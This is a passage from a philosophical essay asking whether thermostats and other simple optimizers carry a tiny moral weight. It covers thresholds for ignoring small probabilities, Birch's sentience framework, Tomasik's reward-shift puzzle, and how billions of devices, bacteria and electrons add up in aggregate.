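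If we ignore probabilities below one in a million, the shared chance in the third row of the table disappears, and we need not sacrifice anyone for ten billion thermostats. The first row doesn't change, because there each thermostat certainly counts for a billionth of a person, so together they count for ten people. Ignoring small probabilities therefore lets people who think thermostats probably don't count avoid the large total, but people who accept a tiny weight would need a cutoff on weights instead.

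This advantage depends on the chance being very small and the weight large. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that thermostats count, and that each would then have 1/100,000 of a person's weight. The expected weight of each is still one billionth, and the expected total is still ten people. But a 1 in 10,000 chance is well above our threshold, so the problem remains. On the figures I gave for the agency-based view, which are invented but not outlandish, an open-minded sceptic's position is closer to this than to a one-in-a-billion chance of full equality.

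The standard objection to ignoring chances below a threshold is that we can make a risk vanish by dividing it finely enough. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that thermostats count. We could split that possibility into ten thousand equally likely ones, each giving thermostats a different exact weight. Each then has a 1 in 10 million chance and falls below the threshold, so we ignore the whole risk just because we described it in more detail.

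One repair is to rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extremes at either end, up to a fixed total probability. Describing the outcomes more finely then makes no difference, because it doesn't change the total. This version also works for the second row of the table, where at least one thermostat almost certainly counts. It keeps nearly all the outcomes in which some thermostats count, whereas a rule applied to each thermostat separately would ignore every one of them. It still discards the shared chance in the third row.

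We can also divide a risk across many decisions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of one in a million or less. If each of many components in many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe would soon happen. The repaired rule does not prevent it if the engineers apply the rule to each component separately.

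This version of the objection applies less to thermostats. A reactor component that holds today may fail tomorrow, so the risks accumulate. But if thermostats don't count today, they won't count tomorrow either. Leaving a million windows open therefore carries the same one-in-a-billion chance of wronging a thermostat as leaving one open, though the harm, if there is any, would be greater. The risks could still accumulate across different kinds of being. Someone who ignores a tiny chance that thermostats count, and does the same for bacteria, spreadsheets and enough other things, may well be wrong about at least one of them.

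### Keeping speculation out of policy

Birch sorts theories by the evidence for them instead of choosing a numerical threshold. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help us design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

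Birch rejects Sebo's starting point as a basis for policy. He thinks being unable to rule out sentience is "too low a bar", because at present we could not rule out anything. A policy discussion also can't consider every improbable theory, because there are too many and their implications conflict. For example, courts let doctors remove organs from brain-dead donors even though we can't rule out that all living tissue is sentient, and Birch thinks the courts are right.

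On this test, adult insects are candidates and nematode worms are investigation priorities, but plants and single-celled organisms are neither. Birch grants that plants adjust their growth in remarkable ways, but animal embryos do so too before they have a nervous system, and nobody takes that as a sign that they are sentient. He also finds the evidence for learning in single-celled organisms weak, since some of it consists of anecdotes from the early 1900s.

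Birch's treatment of nematodes suggests that he would see little evidence of sentience in a thermostat. When a hungry worm crosses a dry surface to reach food, hunger seems to work by directly suppressing the neuron that detects the threat. Birch thinks such a simple mechanism tells us little about sentience, even though the worm looks as if it is weighing a risk against a reward. A thermostat's switch is simpler still. Tomasik's robot, with its miniature global workspace, is a harder case because Birch accepts a global workspace as a possible marker of sentience in AI. He could reply that Tomasik designed the robot to satisfy the theory, and that we should discount markers when we suspect that someone has gamed them.

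Critics question where Birch draws his line. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some scientists do interpret their evidence as supporting sentience in plants and bacteria. If that is merely speculative, they ask, why aren't the theories that locate sentience in the midbrain, on which Birch relies to include insects? (They also say that he places biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, outside the range of reasonable disagreement. In fact he places it inside, as a "highly speculative hypothesis", and objects only to basing policy on it.)

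Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, thinks this concession creates a dilemma. Birch wants to guide policy without taking sides on the nature of consciousness. If he stays neutral, every living thing becomes a candidate and his framework can't guide policy. If he demands the kind of evidence that plants and microbes lack, he takes a side against biopsychists, who regard that evidence as irrelevant.

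Birch answers that biopsychists can accept his framework as long as they admit that their view is speculative for now. Lakhany seems right that this is not neutral, since it uses neuroscience to decide what counts as evidence. But a policy has to rely on some standard of evidence, and the midbrain theories are at least supported by animal experiments. The line is defensible as a rule for governments, which can't take precautions on behalf of everything.

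Birch's test is less useful to a private person who wonders whether thermostats count. Birch argues that we shouldn't base policy on the chance that the systems he excludes are sentient, but he doesn't claim that the chance is zero. His test also concerns sentience alone, although he includes an agency-centred tradition, with Kagan as the example, among the reasonable ethical views. If having goals is enough for moral standing, the lack of evidence that thermostats feel anything doesn't count against them.

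### A parliament of theories

Tomasik distrusts arguments from tiny probabilities of sentience for a different reason. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he says they break down because of considerations such as the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in which the same uncertainty seems to favour opposite choices. Suppose you think it equally likely that a thermostat matters a billionth as much as a person and that it matters exactly as much. The number of thermostats needed to outweigh a person then depends on which of the two you use as the unit. If you set the person at 1, the thermostat's expected weight is about one half, so three thermostats outweigh a person. If you set the thermostat at 1, the person's weight is either a billion or 1, which averages about 500 million, so it takes at least 500 million thermostats to outweigh a person.

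We have been setting a typical human at 1, a choice of unit that favours the thermostat. Sebo could defend this choice by saying that we know what human pleasure and pain are like and are uncertain only about how much of them other beings have. That defence is less convincing if we are also unsure what makes anything matter, because then the value of a human life is uncertain too.

Tomasik prefers to give plants a very tiny weight, and bacteria a much smaller one. In a 2016 note, he calls his own earlier talk of a "probability of sentience" confused. That fits his view that "conscious" is a label we apply to physical processes. If he is right, there is no hidden fact about the thermostat for us to be uncertain about. Someone who thinks there is such a fact has more reason to speak of a chance of sentience.

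But Tomasik still has doubts about his own moral theory. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of his conversation with Muehlhauser, he finds it unappealing that an unusual concern, such as suffering in fundamental physics, could dominate all his others. Part of him would like to care only about complex vertebrates. To balance these views, he uses something like philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary method", in which we imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do.

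This differs from expected weight because a theory gains no extra seats by attaching enormous value to something. Suppose a theory on which thermostats count has 5 of 100 seats, and theories on which they don't count have the other 95. Multiplying the number of thermostats by a billion raises the stakes for the five delegates but gives them no more votes. They could not force the other 95 to sacrifice a person for ten billion thermostats, but they might get some help for thermostats by trading away votes on matters they care less about.

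The method has its own difficulties. We have to decide how the delegates may bargain, and a theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would have no delegate in a parliament of a hundred, so its concerns would be ignored, much as they are under a threshold. The method also protects us only from theories we consider unlikely. If most delegates thought that thermostats count a little, and that enough thermostats could outweigh a person, the parliament could still vote for the sacrifice.

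## Whether a tiny weight removes the absurdity

Even if every delegate agreed that thermostats count for a little, many people would still find the idea absurd. Whether the smallness of the weight helps depends on what they find absurd. In the online essay *Complexity is a cop-out*, the open window appears as a question: is it wrong to leave the windows open in winter when this goes against the thermostat's preference? Someone who laughs at the question might be rejecting any of four claims:

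1. You must shut the window.
2. You have some reason, however slight, to shut it for the thermostat's sake.
3. You wrong the thermostat if you leave it open.
4. The cold room is bad for the thermostat.

If the thermostat's interests have only a tiny weight, it no longer follows that you must shut the window. As in the passer-by's case, even a trifling effort outweighs those interests, at least when only one thermostat is involved. But this reply doesn't make the other claims more believable, and any weight above zero commits its defenders to two of them: that the cold is bad for the thermostat, and that this gives you a reason to act. Someone who finds that ridiculous is unlikely to be reassured that the reason is very weak.

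### Breaking ties

To find out whether we believe in such a weak reason, we need a choice where nothing else is at stake.

*The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) discusses an early example from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In a 1903 book, Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. Later in the book, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of beauty. His view has the same structure as the accepting reply, since it gives unseen beauty a value above zero that matters only when nothing else is at stake.

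We can set up a similar choice for the thermostat. Suppose you are leaving a house that nobody will ever enter again, and you have to press one of two equally easy-to-reach buttons to get out. The left button shuts the window, and the room warms to 20 degrees, the temperature set on the dial. The right button leaves the window open, and the room stays at 14. Nobody else will ever need the fuel. Anyone who thinks the thermostat has some weight must say that you should press the left button, and that tossing a coin would be a slight mistake.

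Some people might prefer the left button because they dislike draughts. To remove that influence, suppose the furnace is broken and the weather will keep the room at 20 degrees whatever you do. The left button leaves the dial at 20, and the right button turns it up to 30. Now the only difference is whether the thermostat's goal is met, and it is hard to care which button you press.

Basl set aside his similar case of the two chess computers because it never comes up in practice. The case of the two buttons is also impractical, but it is useful because nothing in it outweighs the thermostat's claim. If we still have no inclination to press the left button, then our indifference can't be explained by the claim being outweighed.

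Moore's example also shows that we should be careful with such verdicts. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling, and he still believed something similar in 1942. He had given up his judgement about the two worlds because it conflicted with his more general theory of value. He was also asking which world was better, not which was better for somebody. A person might press the left button because a world with a satisfied thermostat seems slightly neater, not for the thermostat's sake.

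### The last person

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive after the collapse of the world system, who destroys every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley thought this was clearly wrong and used it as a counterexample to the principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves.

We can put a thermostat into Routley's story. The last person on earth has an hour to live. A maple stands outside her house, and a working thermostat hangs on the wall inside. If she cuts down the maple for no reason, many people will think she has done something wrong. If she smashes the thermostat, fewer people will probably object. This difference is awkward for anyone who argues that thermostats have interests because maples do. They could reply that the maple loses more, since it would have gone on growing, healing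 and producing seeds. But if the thermostat loses anything at all, destroying it for no reason should seem at least a little wrong.

For some people, a tiny weight will remove the absurdity. Floridi points out in *Information Ethics* that common sense condemns vandalism, and he doubts that Kant's ethics can explain why when no human beings are involved. But we can disapprove of vandalism without thinking that the damaged object has interests. Altshuler observes in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature* that it would also seem objectionable for the last man on Earth to deface Picasso's *Guernica*. He adds that he might feel it was wrong to take an old car apart for its parts, and would still feel this even though it "seems ridiculous upon further reflection". He doubts that readers of the last man story can put future generations out of their minds just because they are told to. Many of his students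 don't think that the last man does anything wrong in most versions of the case.

Hill (1983) suggests another explanation. He describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a flower garden and a huge old avocado tree, then got rid of them because the garden needed work and he wanted more sun. Hill asks what sort of person would do this, and suggests that he may lack the traits that underlie humility and gratitude. Likewise, if the last person spends her final hour smashing appliances, we may object to her character and not to what happens to the thermostat.

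We can test this by supposing that lightning does the damage after she has died. Some people will still feel that something bad has happened if it splits the maple, but hardly anyone will if it burns out the thermostat. So people who disapprove of the hammer are probably judging the person who uses it, although some of the sympathy for the maple may likewise be a response to its beauty or age.

### Owing something to a thermostat

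Defenders of the accepting reply can try to avoid saying that you wrong the thermostat. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who distinguished duties to a thing from duties that merely concern it. McCloskey thought if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve a great painting, it would not be a duty to the painting. Routley similarly argued that it can be wrong to mutilate a tree even if the tree has no right against it. But this distinction helps the defenders less than it seems to, because they believe the thermostat counts for its own sake, which McCloskey did not say of the painting.

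The defenders could say instead that you wrong somebody only if you do something you ought not to do. The passer-by is free to leave the window open, so he wrongs no one. This reply works whenever shutting the window takes any effort, but it does not work for the two buttons. Nothing justifies pressing the right button, so if the thermostat has any claim on you, pressing that button seems to be wrong, and only the thermostat could be the victim. The defenders may say that you would owe it only a very brief apology, but this is no less absurd than owing it a long one.

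Feinberg's view of rocks may explain why giving thermostats only a tiny weight doesn't remove the absurdity. He thought it absurd to say that rocks can have rights, and equally senseless to say that they are too lowly to deserve them. It is as absurd to say that Tuesday weighs a billionth of a gram as to say that it weighs a kilogram. If saying that a thermostat has interests is a mistake of this kind, giving those interests a tiny weight doesn't correct it. The defenders can answer that a thermostat, unlike a rock, has a goal. The question is then whether having a goal means that things can be good or bad for the thermostat.

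### What would be good for it

Suppose the room is at 14 degrees, the dial is at 20, and you want to do the thermostat a favour. You could shut the window and let the room warm up, turn the dial down to 14, or hold a candle near the sensor until it reads 20. In each case the error signal disappears and the heating goes off.

If we tricked a cold person into thinking she was warm, she would still lack what she wanted, which was to be warm. The thermostat's circuit responds the same way to all three favours. McCarthy could say that the candle gives the thermostat a false belief, but this doesn't make anything in the device worse off.

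It is unclear what the thermostat's goal is. It might be to keep the room at 20 degrees, to make the sensor's reading match the dial, or just to eliminate the error signal. These outcomes normally occur together, so the thermostat's ordinary behaviour fits all three goals. If somebody warms the sensor with a candle, the device stops heating as soon as the error signal disappears. If its behaviour determines its goal, as on Kagan's account of desire, we have little basis for saying that warming the sensor with a candle is worse for the thermostat than warming the room.

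Basl's account gives a clearer answer. The designer cared about the temperature of the room, not of the sensor, so a candle next to the thermostat frustrates its ends. Turning the dial doesn't, because the designer meant people to turn it. But this has the odd result that the thermostat next to the candle is badly off even though its internal state is the same as it would be in a warm room. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl himself finds it unnatural to say something similar about psychological interests. He imagines a machine without attitudes that takes itself to be a self-driving car but is really a simulation of one, and he doubts that the mistake makes it worse off.

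If we give the thermostat a tiny weight, we still don't know which of the three favours would do it any good. We have to know what counts as a setback for it before we can multiply that setback by a billionth.

### Adding a constant

We can look up exactly what a learning program is designed to maximise, but we may still not be able to tell whether it is doing well or badly. Tomasik shows this with simple arithmetic.

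A thermostat could learn from rewards. If its reward each hour were minus the number of degrees between the room and the set point, a room six degrees too cold would give it −6. The best reward it could get would be zero, so it seems it would only ever be punished. Tomasik mentions a program for flying helicopters that learned in a similar way, with a penalty based on how far it strayed from its target position.

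Suppose it runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and receives a reward r at each step. It tries to maximise the total

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Now add the same constant, c, to every reward. The new total is

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + Tc

The extra Tc is the same whatever the program does, so whichever actions were best before are still best.

For example, let T be 3. If the thermostat turns the heating on at once, its rewards are −6, −3 and −1, which add up to −10. If it waits, they are −6, −6 and −5, which add up to −17. With 10 added to every reward, the totals become 20 and 13. Turning the heating on at once is still better by 7, but now every reward is positive.

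The result also holds if the program discounts later rewards, because the added constants are discounted equally for every choice. One exception is a robot, imagined by Tomasik, that displays its latest reward to an engineer, who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. The robot can see his face, so a different number may lead it to act differently. Another is a program that is still learning, which may behave differently for a while unless someone adjusts its initial predictions to match the new rewards. But these exceptions don't give us a general way to tell a happy program from a miserable one.

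Tomasik finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on a minus sign, especially since a computer stores negative numbers as just another pattern of zeros and ones. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot with shifted rewards would still yell for help when injured, so the shift would not seem to remove its pain.

Tomasik's first suggestion for separating good experiences from bad ones is that an experience is good if the agent would prefer it to nothing. If the program could end its own life, T would no longer be fixed, and adding a constant would matter. In the example, stopping at once for a total of 0 beats −10 but not 20. This assumes that the program values being dead at 0. It can't learn the value of being dead from experience, so it keeps whatever value it started with. But Tomasik says he would still feel the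 difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he would die, and a simple program has no concept of death. An ordinary thermostat can't switch itself off for good either.

Tomasik finds it more plausible that bad experiences are those an agent tries to avoid and good ones those it seeks. Injury has to feel bad, because an animal that enjoyed recovering from injuries would hurt itself in order to recover. Similarly, an animal rewarded for escaping danger would go looking for danger. But seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another. Tomasik can't say whether a program that balances a pole is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one, and we could also ask whether a thermostat is seeking a warm room or avoiding a cold one.

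Tomasik suggests that animal brains may signal good and bad surprises separately, with dopamine for good ones and serotonin for bad ones, whereas learning programs normally use a single number for both. Adding a second signal wouldn't necessarily help, since many thermostats use one signal for "too cold" and another for "too hot", and neither is obviously the pleasant one.

Last, Tomasik suggests that the character of an experience depends on what else is happening in the brain at the time, which might be why fear feels different from guilt. That may be true of us, but a pole balancer has very few other processes that could shape an experience in this way.

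He does not settle the question. We can often tell a depressed person from a happy one because they behave differently, but the pole balancer does the same thing with either set of rewards. He thinks our uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about running vast numbers of learning programs, perhaps even ones that receive only positive rewards.

The puzzle does less damage to the accepting reply than it may seem. With or without the constant, the learning thermostat does better in a warm room than in a cold one, and that is enough to say that shutting the window would be better for it. We would need a zero point only to say that its life is going badly, or that it would be better off thrown away. However, multiplying every reward by a thousand, like adding a constant, would not change the best actions, so we can't tell from the rewards how large a setback is. That is a problem for anyone who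 wants to call the thermostat's interest tiny on the basis of its rewards.

### Weak reasons that look like none

Defenders of the reply may say that we shouldn't trust our sense of absurdity, because we are bad at telling a very weak reason from no reason at all. *holism, weight, and undercutting* (Schroeder 2008) gives this idea some support. Schroeder asks us to imagine God listing every pro and con of an action. The list might be infinitely long, and our time is limited, so we should care only about the weightiest items. Schroeder concludes that when people say there is a reason to do something, they generally mean a reason strong enough to be worth mentioning. We may therefore deny that there is any reason when there is only a weak one.

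He supports this with a well-known example. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and scurry off, which gives you good reason to believe he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. Many philosophers have judged that what you saw no longer gives you any reason to believe Tom is the thief. But if there were a third identical brother, Tam, concluding that Tom did it would be an even worse mistake than with two. So with two brothers you still had some reason to suspect Tom, which the philosophers overlooked because it was weak.

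A comparison like the one with Tam in Schroeder's example might uncover a similar hidden reason to help the thermostat. Suppose two identical cold rooms each have an open window, and one has a working thermostat on the wall while the other has a brick. You can shut only one window, and nobody will ever use either room. If leaving the thermostat in the cold seems even slightly worse than leaving the brick, then we think there is some reason to help it. But this comparison is less useful than Schroeder's, where we can count the brothers and work out that each new one makes Tom's guilt less likely. We have no independent way to check whether the thermostat has a better claim to help than the brick, so we can't show that someone who doesn't care which window is shut has made a mistake.

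Schroeder's argument also works against both sides. If we can't tell a weight of a billionth from zero, then our feeling that there is no reason to help the thermostat is poor evidence that its weight is zero. A faint feeling that there is some reason would also be poor evidence that its weight is a billionth, so the defenders still need a positive argument for their view.

They also have to explain why the sense of absurdity doesn't fade when the setback gets bigger. A moment of very mild discomfort may not seem worth preventing, but a thousand years of it does. Suppose we leave the thermostat in a cold room for a thousand years. If its weight is one billionth of a person's and the setback is total throughout, this is as bad as about 32 seconds of total setback for a person. We would go to some trouble to spare a stranger half a minute of misery. Most people would feel no such concern for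 the thermostat, which suggests that they are not just rounding a small number down to zero. The defenders can reply that we are also bad at imagining a thousand years.

### When absurdity is evidence

Some views that people now accept once seemed absurd. In 1792 a satirist mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that animals would have to have rights too, which many people now believe. The thermostat objection has the same form, so people who think thermostats count a little may hope that their view will also gain acceptance. But plenty of other ideas that once seemed absurd still do. People also took animals more seriously partly because they came to believe that animals suffer, whereas we already know how a simple thermostat works and don't expect to discover that it has an inner life.

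Misunderstanding can also make a view seem absurd. Animal rights may sound silly to someone who imagines foxes on trial for murder, and less silly once she learns that the laws would restrict only people. Similarly, someone who laughs at the idea that a thermostat matters morally because she thinks she would have to shut the window may stop laughing when she learns that she wouldn't. If she does, her reaction was evidence only against the claim that she must shut it. If she still finds it absurd that the cold could be bad for the thermostat, that counts against the reply.

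Our reactions are weaker evidence when they depend on something irrelevant. Tomasik warns that we can feel too much sympathy or too little. Children become attached to dolls, but it is hard to care about a learning program that runs on a distant cluster of computers with no display. If we painted sad eyes on a thermostat, people might feel sorry for it because of the eyes, and their lack of sympathy for a plain thermostat may be partly due to its lack of eyes. A useful survey would vary the device's appearance without changing how it works. It would also ask separately about duties, reasons, wronging and harm, because asking only whether thermostats matter morally would not distinguish them.

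It also helps if we can explain what our intuition is responding to. *Complexity is a cop-out* argues that the usual answer, that a thermostat is too simple to count, explains very little. If complexity itself made preferences matter, a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way, would have a better claim to moral weight than a plain device that did the same job. If complexity matters because of something it makes possible, we need to know why that thing matters. The essay compares people who don't explain this to Helmut, a man who grew up among blue-eyed people. When he first meets someone with brown eyes, he ignores her welfare because everyone he believes to matter has blue eyes. However sure he is, he has no reason to think that eye colour is what makes people matter. Defenders who say that a thermostat's weight is tiny because the device is simple also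 need to explain why simplicity makes its weight tiny.

A determined defender could still insist that you should press the left button. But people who think nothing can be bad for a thermostat have an objection that doesn't depend on the idea seeming absurd. They can ask why a warm room would be any better for the thermostat than a candle next to its sensor, and giving its interests less weight doesn't answer that question.

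## Adding up billions of tiny weights

Someone who gives a thermostat a billionth of a person's weight can disregard it when deciding about one window, but the world contains a great many thermostats. On additive aggregation, we sum weighted interests across all beings, so enough small ones outweigh any large one. If each device has a weight of w and every setback is the same size, the number of devices it takes to match one person is

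1 ÷ w

If each device has a moral weight of one billionth, a billion devices have a total weight of one. However small the weight, if it is above zero, enough devices will add up to that total, so it matters how many devices there are.

### Twenty billion devices

Good counts of thermostats are hard to find, but market researchers count the "internet of things" (IoT), everyday equipment connected to a network. IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) puts the total at 21.1 billion devices at the end of 2025. Ericsson's *Critical IoT forecast* gives 22.3 billion connections for 2025 and projects 47.1 billion for 2031. These figures do not count simple optimizers specifically, since many connected devices only report a reading and pursue no goal, while most of the thermostats inside ovens, irons and refrigerators are not connected. The category closest to thermostats may be building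 automation, which the research firm Transforma Insights expects to exceed 3 billion connected devices by 2035. Still, 20 billion is a usable round number.

If each device has one millionth of a person's moral weight, 20 billion devices count as much as 20,000 people. At one billionth each, they count as much as 20 people, and at one trillionth, a fiftieth of a person. The total stays below one person only if each device's weight is under 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one twenty-billionth.

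That ceiling falls as sales rise. If Ericsson's forecast is right, it will be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ by 2031. A defender of the accepting reply could choose one trillionth now to leave room for growth, but would then be choosing the weight to fit a market forecast. The weight was supposed to depend on what a thermostat is like, and making more devices doesn't change that.

The totals are less alarming than they look, because people own these devices. There are only two or three for every human being, so together they could rival humanity only if each counted for something like half a person. Most of what goes wrong for a thermostat also goes wrong for its owner. Suppose a faulty software update shuts off the heating in ten million homes for an afternoon. At one billionth each, the thermostats' combined loss is

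10,000,000 × 0.000000001 × 1 = 0.01

which is what we assumed for one person shivering through an afternoon. If there is one person at home in each house, the people's loss is 100,000.

It takes fewer thermostats to change a decision when people have little at stake. We put the passer-by's burden of closing a window at 0.0001 units, which is 100,000 times the thermostat's claim, so the claim is negligible when only one thermostat is involved. But if a switch that was no harder to use closed the windows of 200,000 empty houses where nobody is paying for the heat, the thermostats' claims would add up to 0.0002 units, twice his burden, and he would have to flip it.

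### Bacteria and electrons

If thermostats count because they compare a measurement with a target and act on the difference, it is hard to leave out bacteria. A swimming bacterium compares the sugar level around it with the level a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often when the level is rising. Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics* roughly estimates the numbers of bacteria, insects and humans on Earth (about 10¹⁰ humans), and of hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. The table compares these numbers with those for our devices.

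| Population | Number | Total at one billionth each, in people | Weight at which they equal one person | Weight at which they equal humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Hydrogen atoms | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷¹ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |

If each bacterium had a billionth of a person's moral weight, bacteria together would outweigh humanity by a hundred billion to one. To avoid this, a defender who keeps the thermostat at one billionth has to give a bacterium at least a hundred billion times less weight than the thermostat. That seems hard to justify, since a bacterium, unlike a thermostat, also feeds, repairs and copies itself.

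Tomasik extends the sum to electrons. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of his conversation with Muehlhauser, he thinks a single electron would never affect a practical moral question, but the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons together might. He again uses the example of a table maximiser, and suggests that we expect it to ignore electrons only because it never faces an extreme enough choice. Suppose we offer it either one table or a universe with so many electrons that writing the number down takes a special notation for repeated powers. If each electron is a table to some tiny degree, he says, it is less clear which the agent should prefer.

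An agent that wanted a table and ended up with only electrons would seem to have lost sight of its goal. One could say the same of somebody who began by caring about animals in pain and ended by caring mostly about electrons. Tomasik takes this concern seriously. On the website Reducing Suffering, he sketches a budget that gives 10 percent of his resources to obvious suffering such as that of higher animals, 25 percent to insects and other doubtful cases, 40 percent to digital minds in the far future, and 25 percent to the most speculative questions, including physics. He adopts it partly so that his efforts don't all go to "the suffering neutrinos and gluons". Simply adding up moral weights would not lead to fixed shares like these. If gluons had the largest total, he would have to give them every hour and every dollar that could help them more than anyone else.

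He also argues that choosing a weight far below 10⁻⁷⁰ would only temporarily keep physics from outweighing minds. Physics will carry on after the last mind has gone, because even empty space is thought to fluctuate. Tomasik generously allows 10²⁰⁰ years for intelligent computation, but cites an estimate that the fluctuations would take 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years to produce a new big bang. Over that much time, almost any weight above zero would give physics the larger total. He grants that cosmologists may revise this picture, and mentions a 2014 proposal by Sean Carroll and colleagues that space stops fluctuating once it has settled down.

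### What a decision can change

A total of 10⁷¹ people's worth of hydrogen tells us nothing about what to do until we know what our actions would change. For a particular decision, the formula should be

effect = number of beings affected × weight × change in each one's interest

If nothing we do affects an atom, the last term is zero, and so is the product. Tomasik doubts that we could manage atoms one by one, since whatever managed them would have to be made of many atoms. He also has little idea which physical processes would be worse than others. He wonders whether the sun might be more painful than an asteroid, but calls trying to find out almost absurd at present. Still, he thinks a very advanced civilisation might alter physics on a large scale, so he would not put the last term at exactly zero.

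Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that if microbes had the same moral weight as people, taking antibiotics would appear monstrous. Even if each bacterium had one billionth of a person's weight, a course of antibiotics that killed a trillion bacteria would do as much harm as killing a thousand people, provided that dying is a total setback for each bacterium.

The size of the change matters as much as the number of beings. Reducing Suffering compares people with atoms but notes that a person in great pain counts for orders of magnitude more than one with an itch. The total of 20 people for the world's devices applies only if every device is suffering a total setback. If only one in a thousand is failing to reach its goal at any given moment, the total is 0.02 people.

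The small-interest version of the reply doesn't avoid large totals either. The formula multiplies weight by interest, so 20 billion thermostats still count as much as 20 people.

### The rebugnant conclusion

Additive aggregation also applies to choices about who will exist. Derek Parfit showed how it can lead, by steps that each look reasonable, to a result that many people reject. In Sebo's version, we start with a million people with a million units of pleasure each. We could instead have two million people with 999,999 units each, which seems better, since there are twice as many people and they are almost as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better again. If we keep going, we reach an unimaginably large population whose members have only one unit each but far more pleasure in total than the original million. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the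 idea that we should choose this population.

Sebo's rebugnant conclusion replaces the barely happy people with ants. Under this conclusion, if we had to choose between creating humans and creating ants, we should create the ants if they would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. Sebo advises utilitarians to accept this in theory. They could avoid it by, for instance, denying that human and ant pleasures are comparable, but he thinks accepting it is better than giving up part of utilitarianism. He also puts little trust in our dislike of the conclusion, because self-interest and our poor grasp of large numbers would make it seem wrong even if it were right.

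Sebo thinks utilitarians can often avoid acting on it in practice. We know much better how to give good lives to a few large animals than to vast numbers of insects, most of which die young. Humanity also has to survive to look after larger populations later. And real choices involve mixtures of large and small animals, not humans or ants alone. He guesses that utilitarianism will not require us to prioritize creating small animals in the near future, though he thinks we should consider them much more than we do and that the far future may be different.

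His practical advice helps less against the combined weight of thermostats, which are easy and cheap to satisfy. Dying young can't spoil an otherwise good life for a thermostat. Humanity would still need to survive, at least to build thermostats and supply their power.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong accuse Sebo of leading his readers "right to the edge" of giving humans much lower priority, then holding back on contingent, practical grounds. Their own essay, which appeared in the journal *Ethics* in April 2026, combines a moral premise with a scientific one. The moral premise is that the concern we owe to a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The scientific one is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. With about 10¹⁹ insects, the sum is

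10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

or about a thousand times the human population, on the round figure of 10¹⁰. They ask why, on such principles, it would not be "proportionate" to raze London to prevent the enormous number of insect deaths that occur there every year. A panel of ordinary citizens would surely refuse. But if each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience, then even a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient would give them about a hundred representatives for every human one.

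One of the two philosophers is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually receives, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

People who think thermostats count face the same choice, but they can avoid it more easily. Biologists study what insects can feel, so somebody who dislikes the result for insects has to dispute either the science or the moral principle. Nobody has evidence that a thermostat's weight is one billionth rather than one trillionth, so a defender who finds the total too high can pick a lower weight. But this also shows how little evidence there was for the first weight.

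### How many thermostats are in a building?

These sums also assume that we know what to count as one device. Imagine an office building with 300 rooms, each with a sensor and a control loop that opens or closes a valve to hold the room at its target temperature. On each of the 20 floors, another loop adjusts the rooms' targets to keep the floor's energy use within a limit. A single program in the basement runs all of these loops. The building might contain one simple optimizer if we count only the program, 300 if we count the room loops, 321 if we count the program and every loop, or more if we count subroutines. If each of the world's 20 billion devices contained 300 optimizers, the weight each optimizer would need for them to equal one person together would fall from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to less than 2 × 10⁻¹³.

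Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, raises this problem for minds in general. He thinks minds have no sharp boundaries and that small ones can be parts of larger ones. His usual method is to identify the most obvious levels of organisation and the distinct individuals at each level, weigh each individual by how sentient it seems, and add up the weights. He admits that the total depends on where we happen to draw the boundaries. We could count each lung separately or the pair as one, and "each subroutine or just the whole program".

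We could avoid counting parts and wholes together by choosing a single level. Tomasik tests this on a well-known thought experiment in which the people of China carry out the functions of a single brain by telephoning one another. He believes this would create a collective mind. Counting only the smallest minds would leave out the collective one, while counting only the largest would leave out the citizens, who are still conscious. The smallest minds might also be far smaller than people, and the largest might be the whole multiverse. In the office building, if we counted only the largest optimizer, a program controlling three rooms and one controlling three thousand would oddly each count once.

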